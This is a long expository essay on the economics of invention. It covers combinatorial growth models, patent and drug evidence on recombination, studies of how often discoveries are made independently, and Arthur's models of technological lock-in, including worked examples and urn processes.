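An essay on the website New Things Under the Sun, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, illustrates the argument with numbers. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. By the fifth round there are 1.6 million new pairs, and by the sixth 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the American economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year if it did nothing else. From the sixth round on, having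 more ideas to combine no longer speeds up growth. Growth then depends on research spending, and since successful research enlarges the economy, growth settles at a steady rate.

Growth stays steady only if the share of good pairs stays the same. If good pairs become harder to find, growth can stop, and if they become easier to find, it can keep accelerating. Weitzman could describe these cases but had no way to tell which one applies.

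*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives steady growth differently, by supposing that combinations vary in quality and that excellent ones are extremely rare. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, an inventor has to examine two combinations on average to beat a quality of 0, but more than three million to beat a quality of 5. The number of combinations grows explosively, but improving on the best one also becomes much harder, and the two effects offset each other. This works only if people can sort through the possibilities at almost no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl doubt that even artificial intelligence could keep this up indefinitely, since 266 ideas already allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. That number doesn't settle the question, because a good searcher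 never considers most combinations, but it does show that faster testing alone cannot keep pace with their growth.

Old parts also fall out of use. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, begin with a model in which any two inventions may combine, however old, so the rate of invention is proportional to N², where N is the number of inventions so far. In this model N reaches infinity at a finite date, which they estimated as 2027 by fitting the curve to American patents since 1980. Such dates deserve little trust. Koppl and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and others predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population has instead been falling since about 1970.

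Solé and colleagues then make each invention less likely to serve as a part as newer ones accumulate. If its usefulness fades exponentially, the rate of invention becomes

dN/dt = (μ/γ²)(1 − e^(−γN))²

where μ is the chance that two current inventions combine and γ is the speed of ageing. While N is small this is almost the same as μN², so growth looks explosive. When N is large the bracket approaches 1 and the rate settles at a constant μ/γ². Inventors by then draw on a pool of recent inventions that no longer grows, because old ones leave it as fast as new ones enter. Total inventions still increase, but only in a straight line.

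This result depends on the form of ageing. If usefulness fades slowly enough for very old inventions to remain in occasional use, runaway growth is still possible. Solé and colleagues also measure an invention's age by the number of later inventions rather than in years. If parts aged in years, a fast enough burst of invention would enlarge the pool of recent parts and could outpace the ageing.

### What patents and drugs show

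Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied how technologies were combined in American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners assign each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. The system has about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. Youn and colleagues treated each code as a building block and the set of codes on a patent as a combination, then counted how many codes and combinations had appeared by a given year.

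Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer while new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent.

The slowdown in new building blocks may be partly due to how patents are classified. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents, so the code is dated to the first patent that fits it. Recent technologies may not have codes yet. The codes also cover only what is new in a patent, and a patent usually protects a component, not a whole machine such as a jet engine. The steady 60 per cent is a more reliable finding, but each patent can add at most one combination, so the number of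 combinations could never have exceeded the number of patents.

A smaller study of chemistry defines a part more precisely. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and 13 per cent contained a group that no earlier drug had. New groups became rarer over time. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew a stronger response from the stock market and more citations from later patents, so new parts may be important out of proportion to their number. The study covers only one class of drugs, but its results match the patent record, in which inventors now mostly rearrange existing parts.

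The patents are also evidence against random tinkering. Youn and colleagues estimate that inventors who chose combinations at random would repeat one about once in 10,000 times, yet 40 per cent of patents reuse a combination. Inventors return to a few heavily used combinations, and about half of the patents with several codes now draw them all from a single class, up from roughly 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War. Examiners use old codes hardly more often than newer ones. The random models can therefore predict acceleration and clustering correctly even though they misdescribe how people search.

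### The missing inventor

Koppl and colleagues' equation gives the number of goods without referring to any particular good or person. Arthur and Polak's simulation does show which circuits appear, but only because they specified in advance what people would want.

Diamond, who objects to this absence of people, finds two versions of the theory in *Explaining Technology*. In the core version, technology advances by "slow, grinding probability". In the other, tinkerers and entrepreneurs play a role, but their actions don't change the equation because P and the weights are fixed. Letting P depend on people's choices would fix this, but bad enough choices could then reduce P to zero, so the takeoff would no longer be inevitable.

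He also doubts that counting goods measures progress. The assembly line raised output enormously by making identical cars, and the iPhone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera with a single device. In both cases knowledge grew while the variety of goods stayed the same or shrank. This is a stronger objection to the equation than the complaint that it leaves out people, because a formula for a whole population can be accurate without mentioning any member of it, as insurers' mortality tables are.

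Whether particular inventors matter depends on what would have happened without them. If somebody else would soon have put the same parts together, the invention would have come only a little later, and the equation can leave the inventor out with almost no loss of accuracy. Otherwise, P is not fixed by the stock of parts. We can't tell which is true from the curve of economic growth, but cases in which several people independently made the same invention can help.

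## How often the same invention is made more than once

By the 1930s engineers in several countries knew how to build compressors and turbines, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine independently. Arthur's theory of origins leads one to expect this. If the only obstacle to an invention is that its parts don't exist yet, then once they do, anyone who knows them and wants the result can try to combine them, and more than one person should succeed. If the invention required an exceptional individual, a second inventor at about the same time would be a remarkable coincidence.

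Sociologists call an invention or discovery a multiple if several people made it independently, and a singleton if only one person or team did. A multiple is good evidence that none of its inventors was indispensable, but a singleton is much weaker evidence that its inventor was, because news of a success gives everyone else a reason to stop working on the problem. William Ogburn wrote in 1922 that once an invention is widely known, there is no occasion to invent it again.

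### Lists of multiples

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. They collected the list from histories of science, so most entries are discoveries rather than machines. Four observers reported sunspots in 1611. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Some entries depend on what counts as the same invention. For the incandescent lamp, the list names Jobard in 1838 and Starr in 1846, whereas later writers usually name Edison and Swan.

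Ogburn also believed that people had probably invented the wheel only once. He suggested that everywhere else must have lacked some necessary condition, perhaps a cutting tool or a type of ground. That may be true, but anyone can say the same about any invention that failed to appear, so no counterexample could count against the theory.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 proposal that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons, the discoveries made only once, are the cases that need explaining. One of his reasons was that other scientists later made many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. These cases are better evidence than ordinary multiples, because news of Cavendish's results could not have stopped anyone from looking.

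Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. He pointed out that historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) writes that two or more independent teams arrived at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. He reports Ogburn and Thomas as finding that inventors only rarely have an idea that nobody else develops. They could not have found this, because all 148 inventions they listed had been made more than once, and working out how rare single inventions are would require counting those too.

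Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers, though most patents never lead to a suit.

Lemley is more convincing on why several people make the same invention. If batteries become cheaper and last longer, for example, many people will think of making portable versions of devices that used to need a wall socket. In Arthur's terms, a component has improved and several inventions have become possible together. Lemley adds that inventions made only once often come from an accident or error in an experiment, which others are unlikely to repeat. But even accidents can recur. Tyndall and Gratia both noticed the effect of *Penicillium* before Fleming did.

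### Multiples and chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used the lists to argue almost the opposite of inevitability. He fitted them to a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of bringing it about. If a discovery has μ successful discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

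If μ is 1, 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Multiples therefore make up 42 per cent of the discoveries that somebody made. A historian would find many multiples, even though more than a third of possible discoveries were never made.

Simonton summarises the results in *Abstracts 1-199*. In 1978 he reported that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, so the progress of science and technology is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he tested three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the *zeitgeist* (the intellectual conditions of the time) and then individual genius.

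More recent evidence casts doubt on the Poisson fit. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared four collections of multiples: Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later list of 1,434, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. All four have a long tail, with more discoveries made by many people than a Poisson distribution predicts. The likely reason is that μ varies, because some problems attract many researchers and others very few.

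Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but this does not follow. For the same average number of discoverers, more discoveries go unmade when attention is spread unequally, because the neglected ones have so little chance.

Their citation method is also generous in what it counts as a repeated discovery. They treat papers as the same breakthrough if they are highly cited and displace the same earlier work. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work before he and Crick built their model.

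Other researchers have found a similar problem when they checked cases individually. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to look for simultaneous discoveries and checked 80 papers. Of the 64 they classed as simultaneous discoveries, only 34 were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

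### Rates for ordinary papers and patents

Estimating the rate of duplication requires a set of discoveries chosen without regard to whether anyone duplicated them. Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*, another essay for New Things Under the Sun.

The best data come from structural biology. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein normally deposit their model in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when separate teams had finished work on closely related proteins. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins.

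An older survey gives a similar figure. By Clancy's account, Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966 whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the risk about 2.5 per cent per project. The career figure is much larger because a career contains many projects. At 2.5 per cent per project, someone who completed forty would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

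Patent records give a far lower rate. Until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent. This rate covers only disputes that reached a decision, so it leaves out everyone who gave up before applying or settled.

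Clancy also estimates how often people later reinvent patented inventions. Of 1.4 million American patents issued from 1999 to 2007, about 14 per cent later served as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. Many of the rejected applicants only had to narrow their claims. Using separate data on the fate of applications, Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were fatal, which implies that at most about 8 per cent of the patented inventions were reinvented within a decade.

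He calls this an upper bound, but it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the rejected applicants had probably read the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, so their inventions were not independent. Other people who could have reinvented something will have searched the records, found the patent and dropped the idea.

### Working out the chance of rediscovery

What one really wants to know is whether somebody else would have made the discovery if the first person had not. Clancy gets a rough answer by treating the risk of being beaten as the yearly chance that another person publishes the idea. If that chance is p, the probability that nobody has published after 20 years is

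(1 − p)²⁰

If the risk is 3 per cent a year, 54 per cent of such ideas (0.97²⁰) would remain unfound after two decades. At 2 per cent a year, 67 per cent would. If a project takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent risk covers the whole project, 74 to 82 per cent would remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays constant, but Arthur's theory gives a reason to doubt this. New components can make a difficult invention easy, so the chance may rise over time. It can also fall if researchers lose interest in the problem. Clancy mentions both possibilities but has no evidence showing which is more common.

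### Rates for major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, looked at famous inventions instead. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other inventors. He found multiple efforts to make 105 of them (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

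The 33 cases in between include descriptions and failed attempts, which Potter counted if the idea could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own. He probably never built one, because the materials of the time were not good enough. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Such cases show that several people had the same idea, but not that a second person would have made it work. The 38 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to whether a technology would have appeared anyway.

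Potter cites a report that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in America.

Potter found little change in the overall rate of multiples between 1800 and 1970, and little difference between kinds of invention, such as chemical and mechanical. Models of combination assume that the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventors. If so, one might expect inventors to spread out and multiples to become rarer. The rate of multiple successes may have fallen somewhat in the twentieth century, but it varies too much from decade to decade to be sure.

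Even a rate this high does not mean these inventions were inevitable. In Simonton's Poisson model, a 38 per cent share of multiples corresponds to an average of about 0.9 successful inventors per possible invention, which would leave about 41 per cent of possible inventions with none. The model is too simple for anyone to take this number literally, and the true average is probably higher because success discourages rivals. But a timeline of inventions can only include things that somebody invented, so Potter's count cannot rule out many possible inventions that nobody made.

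### Whether the inventors were independent

Potter excluded obvious copying, such as the case of Thomas Hancock, who worked out how to vulcanise rubber after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In less obvious cases Potter generally trusted historians who called the efforts independent, and he admits he will have made some mistakes.

People who separately make similar inventions may often have been partly influenced by the same information. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied patents from engineers who develop mobile-phone standards, where public records show who attended each meeting and which documents everyone received. Similar inventions were more likely after companies had received the same information about the problems to be solved. The effect was strongest when the inventors had attended the same meeting, which raised the likelihood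 up to about fivefold, though only to about 2 per cent.

Ogburn's conditions for an invention include shared information about a problem, so that sharing does not weaken his case much. Conversation weakens it more, because a person who got half of an idea from a rival at a meeting might not have had the idea otherwise. Two patents then look like two independent chances of success when there was little more than one.

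### Why important inventions have more inventors

The rates of 3 per cent for proteins and 38 per cent for major inventions are compatible if important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein measured this in structural biology. They used facts known before anyone began work, such as whether a protein occurs in humans, to estimate how many citations its structure was likely to receive. More teams worked on the proteins with higher estimates, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved also received more citations over five years, 26 against 17.

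If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent instead of 3, only 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of ideas are still undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy chose 10 per cent as an illustration, and nobody has measured the rate for major inventions. Still, a moderate difference in yearly chances can make one kind of idea nearly certain to appear and another unlikely to. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust but that its branches and twigs could have been quite different.

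The argument depends on people recognising an idea as important beforehand, which is its weak point. Clancy worries that few people will be working on ideas whose value becomes clear only later. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, as well as inventions with an obvious use, such as the miner's safety lamp, and that the overall rate of repeated invention is still high. He accepts that this is weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for the two groups.

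Funding bodies in the 1960s wanted to avoid paying several teams to solve the same problem. Merton warned that with only one team at work, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable". He also answered those who credit progress to genius, arguing that a great scientist does what a considerable number of lesser ones would eventually have done between them. On that view, losing a genius delays discoveries, and how long depends on how many others are interested.

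Artificial intelligence has made it possible to test more directly whether existing knowledge leads different people to the same ideas. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that generates research hypotheses from published work. Its developers gave it only the literature up to 1 January 2026 and checked whether other researchers later published the same ideas. Of 103 hypotheses, others published 40 (39 per cent), or 27 on a stricter count of matching papers. The rate varied by topic, from 17 to 67 per cent.

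The result supports the view that many next steps are available to anyone who has read the literature, though the finding depends on how loosely one matches a hypothesis to a paper, and a hypothesis is much less than a finished result. Independent duplicates of finished work may be harder to find in a field like this, because preprints spread new ideas within months and leave rivals little time to finish the same work separately (Huang, 2026, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*).

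### Scientists cut off from each other

One inventor's success stops others from trying, but this problem disappears if the others don't hear about it. War and politics have occasionally kept such news from inventors, and Clancy reviews two cases.

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, a typical paper was about as close in subject to the most similar papers from the other camp as to those from its own country. During the war, the two sides' papers became slightly less similar each year. Afterwards the gap stopped growing but did not close.

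If existing knowledge determined what scientists would find next, two groups that began with the same knowledge in 1914 should have stayed closer together. But titles show what people worked on, not whether they reached the same results, and wartime governments may have given their scientists different problems to work on. Four years is also a short time for a missed discovery to turn up.

The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely out of contact for decades. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow from the 1930s. His student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and later founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had asked everyone in America who might know about a problem that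 had puzzled him for 20 years. After the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. American citations of Soviet papers rose sharply once contact resumed.

This is the best evidence that knowledge can stay undiscovered for decades even when able people have the means to find it. One teacher seems to have decided which subjects a whole country pursued. Yet by Clancy's reading, the opening of the Soviet Union had no clear effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. Either the most important results had crossed the border anyway or Americans had found their own versions. He proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that stayed unknown abroad and counting how many had an American counterpart. If most did, isolation deprived the Americans mainly of details, but if few did, even major results can depend on who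 happens to be working on them.

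## How small early leads decide which technology wins

In Arthur's example of an island where drivers could settle on either side of the road, each driver who chose a side made that side a little safer for the next driver. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, could therefore decide the outcome only while the two groups were about equal.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that accidents like this do much lasting harm in real markets, but their 1997 paper *An Overview of Path Dependence* includes a hypothetical case that ends badly. Most drivers would rather keep right, but one early driver swerves left to avoid a puddle. Others see a car on the left and join it for safety, and everyone ends up on the side that most of them dislike, even though each driver behaved sensibly.

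Arthur wanted to know why chance events add up in some markets but cancel out in most. To answer that, he had to explain why users attract more users and find a way to track buyers one at a time.

### Why users attract more users

One reason is what the economist Nathan Rosenberg called learning by using. People who operate a machine find its faults, makers correct them, and the next buyer gets a better machine. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air.

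Compatibility can also strengthen an early lead. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish its direct and indirect effects. Speakers of a language gain directly when other people learn it, because they have more people to talk to. Computer owners gain indirectly, because more owners attract more people to write programs. The technology itself need not improve, and Puffert gives railway gauges as an example.

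Costs can also fall with scale. An article in strategy+business gives the example of software, where the first copy requires a large investment and later copies cost very little. Arthur's own example is freight. If road and rail both become cheaper per ton as traffic grows, a well-timed lobbying effort or a new industrial district could give one of them extra traffic, which would lower its costs and draw in more customers. Different countries could then come to rely on different modes.

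Finally, use reduces doubt about how good a technology is. In a model by the economist Robin Cowan, each trial improves the technology and people learn more about its quality, so a cautious buyer has two reasons to prefer a technology that others have tried.

Not every technology benefits from popularity. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. In cotton spinning, the ring frame and the mule shared the market into the 1920s because mill owners had access to different cotton. The ring frame was more efficient but needed cotton from a narrow range of grades, while the mule could spin a wider range.

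### Two kinds of buyer

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each takes one unit of A or B and keeps it. Half of the buyers, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. What they get also depends on how many people have already chosen each technology, n_A and n_B:

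| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The natural preferences mean that a_R is greater than b_R and b_S is greater than a_S. The numbers r and s are what each earlier user adds to the payoff. Returns to adoption increase if r and s are positive, are constant if they are zero, and diminish if they are negative.

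Arthur's observer knows everything in the table but not the order in which buyers arrive, which is determined by small events. To this observer, the next buyer is equally likely to be an R-agent or an S-agent.

Suppose returns increase, and let d = n_A − n_B be A's lead. An S-agent will go against personal taste and choose A if

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B, that is, if d > (b_S − a_S)/s

In the same way, an R-agent will choose B if

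d < −(a_R − b_R)/r

Between these two thresholds, R-agents take A and S-agents take B, so the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. This is called a random walk. Beyond either threshold, both types choose the technology that is ahead, so its lead grows with every sale, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

### A worked example

Suppose each type prefers its favourite by 4.25, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its payoff. Either technology locks in when its lead exceeds 4.25/0.5 = 8.5 users, which means a lead of 9, since leads are whole numbers. When A leads by 8, an S-agent would gain 4 from A's extra users but lose 4.25 by giving up its favourite, so it buys B. When A leads by 9, the gain rises to 4.5, and the S-agent buys A.

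A coin-toss walk that starts at zero takes on average 9 × 9 = 81 steps to get 9 away in either direction, so lock-in takes 81 adopters on average. If A needs a lead of L_A to lock in and B needs a lead of L_B, A's chance of winning from a lead of d is

(d + L_B)/(L_A + L_B)

A's chance of winning is 9/18, or one half, at the start. It rises to 12/18, or two in three, if A gets 3 ahead, and to five in six if A gets 6 ahead. After nine buyers, one technology or the other is at least 3 ahead in about half of all cases. The odds shift with every sale and an early lead can still disappear, so lock-in is not a single moment at which chance stops mattering.

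The formula also shows that strong preferences help a technology win, because its supporters hold out longer. Suppose S-agents prefer B by 8.75 instead of 4.25. A now needs a lead of 18 to win them over, while B still needs a lead of only 9 to win over the R-agents. A's chance of winning at the start falls to 9/27. A still wins one time in three, even though B is better for buyers overall, because S-agents lose more under A than R-agents lose under B.

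Everything so far assumes that the two types are equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a paper on computer models, gives the odds when they are not. That appendix relies on the standard solution to the gambler's ruin problem, about a player who bets until either the player or the house is broke. With lock-in at 9 and R-agents making up a share p of arrivals, A's chance of winning from an even start is

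1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁹)

If R-agents are 55 per cent of buyers, A wins 86 per cent of the time, and still wins 72 per cent of the time when B is 3 adopters ahead. If they are 60 per cent, A wins more than 97 per cent of the time. In the model, then, small events decide the contest when the rivals are closely matched, but a modest difference in how many people prefer each one makes the winner fairly predictable.

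The time to lock-in also depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Halving r and s doubles the lead a technology needs, and because the average wait grows with the square of that lead, it becomes about four times as long. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated Arthur's model in markets of 10,000 adopters. Every run locked in when r and s were about 0.01, but many did not at 0.005. Arthur's result that one technology must eventually take the whole market assumes an endless supply of buyers. In a real market, people may move on to something new before lock-in happens.

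### When small events cancel out

Arthur compares increasing returns with the other two cases by asking four questions about the market.

- Is it efficient? It is if the versions people adopt always pay at least as well as those they could have adopted instead.
- Is it flexible? It is if a small change in one technology's payoff, such as a small subsidy, can always affect somebody's later choice.
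- Is it predictable? It is if the observer can make a forecast of the market shares in advance whose error shrinks to nothing as more people buy.
- Do small events average out? They do if different orders of arrival lead to the same shares. Arthur's word for this is "ergodic".

| Guaranteed? | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | No |
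| Flexible | No | Yes | No |
| Predictable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small events average out | Yes | Yes | No |

With constant returns, R-agents always buy A and S-agents always buy B. The lead still wanders, and after 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100. But A's share of the market is ½ + d/2n, where d is A's lead and n is the total number of buyers, so a lead of 100 gives A only 50.5 per cent. Chance therefore affects market shares less as the number of buyers grows. The market isn't flexible, because a subsidy too small to overcome a buyer's taste changes nothing.

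With diminishing returns, a technology that gets too far ahead becomes less attractive, and both types of buyer then choose the one that is behind. If r and s are −0.5 in the worked example, the lead cannot exceed 9, so after 1,000 buyers each technology has between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the market. A small subsidy does affect later choices here, because it moves the point at which buyers switch.

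With increasing returns, an observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate the odds. When the two are evenly matched, the best forecast of A's share is 50 per cent, but the actual share will end up at either 0 or 100. A government cannot easily reverse the result. At a lead of 9, S-agents prefer A by only 0.25, so a small subsidy for B could win them back. At a lead of 100 they prefer A by 45.75, and the gap widens by 0.5 with every sale. Arthur therefore advised governments that have a clear favourite to support it at the outset. If they wait and try to keep a balance, a small subsidy will not revive the loser, and one large enough to do so may drive out the leader.

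### How the slower improver can win

Differences of taste make the outcome unpredictable, but a market can also end up with the worse technology when all the buyers are identical. Arthur's 1989 article has a table of payoffs for such a case. Part of it, as Margolis and Liebowitz reproduce it, is:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
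| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 34 |

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. That raises A's payoff to 10.1 and leaves B's at 4, so each later buyer has even more reason to choose A. B never gets a user, even though its payoff would rise three times as fast as A's with each one.

How much buyers lose by all choosing A instead of B depends on how many of them there are. If each buyer's payoff depends only on the number of earlier adopters, and the payoffs rise evenly between the columns of the table, 100 buyers would receive a total of 1,495 from A or 1,885 from B. The totals are equal at 61 buyers, and with only 50, A is the better choice.

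No small events are involved here, and the observer can predict the result exactly. A market can therefore be inefficient or unpredictable without being both.

Margolis and Liebowitz object that the table depends on a special condition. The technology that is worse for the first few users has to gain more from popularity, so that the two payoff lines cross. If one technology is ahead at every number of users, identical buyers will choose it. The objection is fair for the table, but it doesn't apply to a market where buyers have different tastes. In the worked example with strong S-agents, an extra user adds 0.5 to the payoff of either technology, so the lines never cross, yet the technology that gives buyers less in total still wins a third of the time.

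### Balls in an urn

Real buyers don't fall into two uniform types. Arthur noted in 1983 that if everyone's preferences differ, the chance that the next buyer takes A rises gradually as A gets further ahead, without sharp thresholds. He studied such markets with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, using models in which balls accumulate in an urn.

The simplest of these, the Pólya urn, starts with one black ball and one white ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Black balls stand for users of A and white balls for users of B, so each new buyer copies a randomly chosen earlier buyer. The share of black balls eventually settles, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

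In the general version, which Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, traces to the three mathematicians of the title, the chance that the next ball is black can depend on the current share of black balls in any way. Call the share x and the chance π(x). If the urn holds n balls, adding one changes the share on average by

(π(x) − x)/(n + 1)

The share therefore tends to rise where π(x) is greater than x and to fall where π(x) is smaller. Early buyers matter so much because of the division by n + 1. When 10 users are evenly split, the next buyer moves A's share by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points when 1,000 users are evenly split.

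The theorem Arthur used is related to the strong law of large numbers, under which the proportion of heads in a long run of fair tosses settles at one half. If π is continuous, the share in the urn also settles, with probability one, at a point where π(x) = x. But there can be several such points, and which one the share reaches depends on what happened early on.

The share can settle at only some of the points where π(x) = x. If π(x) is above x to the left of the point and below x to the right, a share that drifts away comes back. If the reverse is true, any small drift grows and the share will not stay there. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) states the condition as a slope: a point is stable only if π rises less steeply than x there. In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski conclude that early random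 fluctuations select one of the many possible structures.

For example, suppose the chance of choosing each of two technologies is proportional to the square of its market share. A technology with 60 per cent of the market then attracts 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, of new buyers. An even split satisfies π(x) = x, but it is unstable, so a small lead tends to grow. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the general result that, with any power greater than 1, one technology ends up with the whole market, and which one is a matter of chance.

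Feedback can also stop short of monopoly. Suppose each new buyer asks three randomly chosen earlier buyers what they use, follows the majority with probability p, and otherwise does the opposite. The majority of three favours A with probability 3x² − 2x³, so

π(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³)

The slope of π at an even split is 1.5(2p − 1), which is less than 1 when p is below 5/6. Below that value the market always returns to an even split, whatever happened early on. Above it, the even split is unstable and two new resting points appear. At p = 0.9 they are 85 per cent and 15 per cent, so one technology dominates but the other keeps a share of the market, which falls to zero only at p = 1.

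If buyers ask just one earlier buyer, the slope is 2p − 1, which is less than 1 for any p below 1, and the market always ends up evenly split. Imitation alone is therefore not enough for lock-in. There must be some market share at which gaining one more percentage point of the market raises a technology's share of new buyers by more than one percentage point.

### Increasing returns without a monopoly

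In models of competing technologies, increasing returns don't always lead to monopoly, though people often summarise Arthur's result that way. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023), which opens with the competition between electric cars and their rivals, considers different ways a technology's attractiveness can depend on its number of customers. Depending on that relationship, the result can be a monopoly or a lasting split, which may be decided by chance or predictable in advance.

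In *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence to a Stable Market Structure*, Bassanini and Dosi criticise economists who explain one technology's dominance by saying that its returns increase without limit. They attribute this explanation to a misreading of Arthur and offer a counterexample.

A small change to the two-type model shows how such a counterexample can work. Suppose each type prefers its favourite by 1, and n earlier users add 0.5 × ln(1 + n) to the payoff, where ln is the natural logarithm. The payoff now rises without limit, but each new user adds less than the one before. An S-agent switches to A only when

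(1 + n_A)/(1 + n_B) > e² ≈ 7.4

Buyers therefore respond to the ratio between the two technologies, not the difference. Because the two types of buyer arrive equally often, the ratio approaches 1, even though the difference keeps changing at random. Lock-in almost never happens unless the first seven buyers are all of one type, which has a probability of about 1.6 per cent. Without lock-in, A and B share the market permanently.

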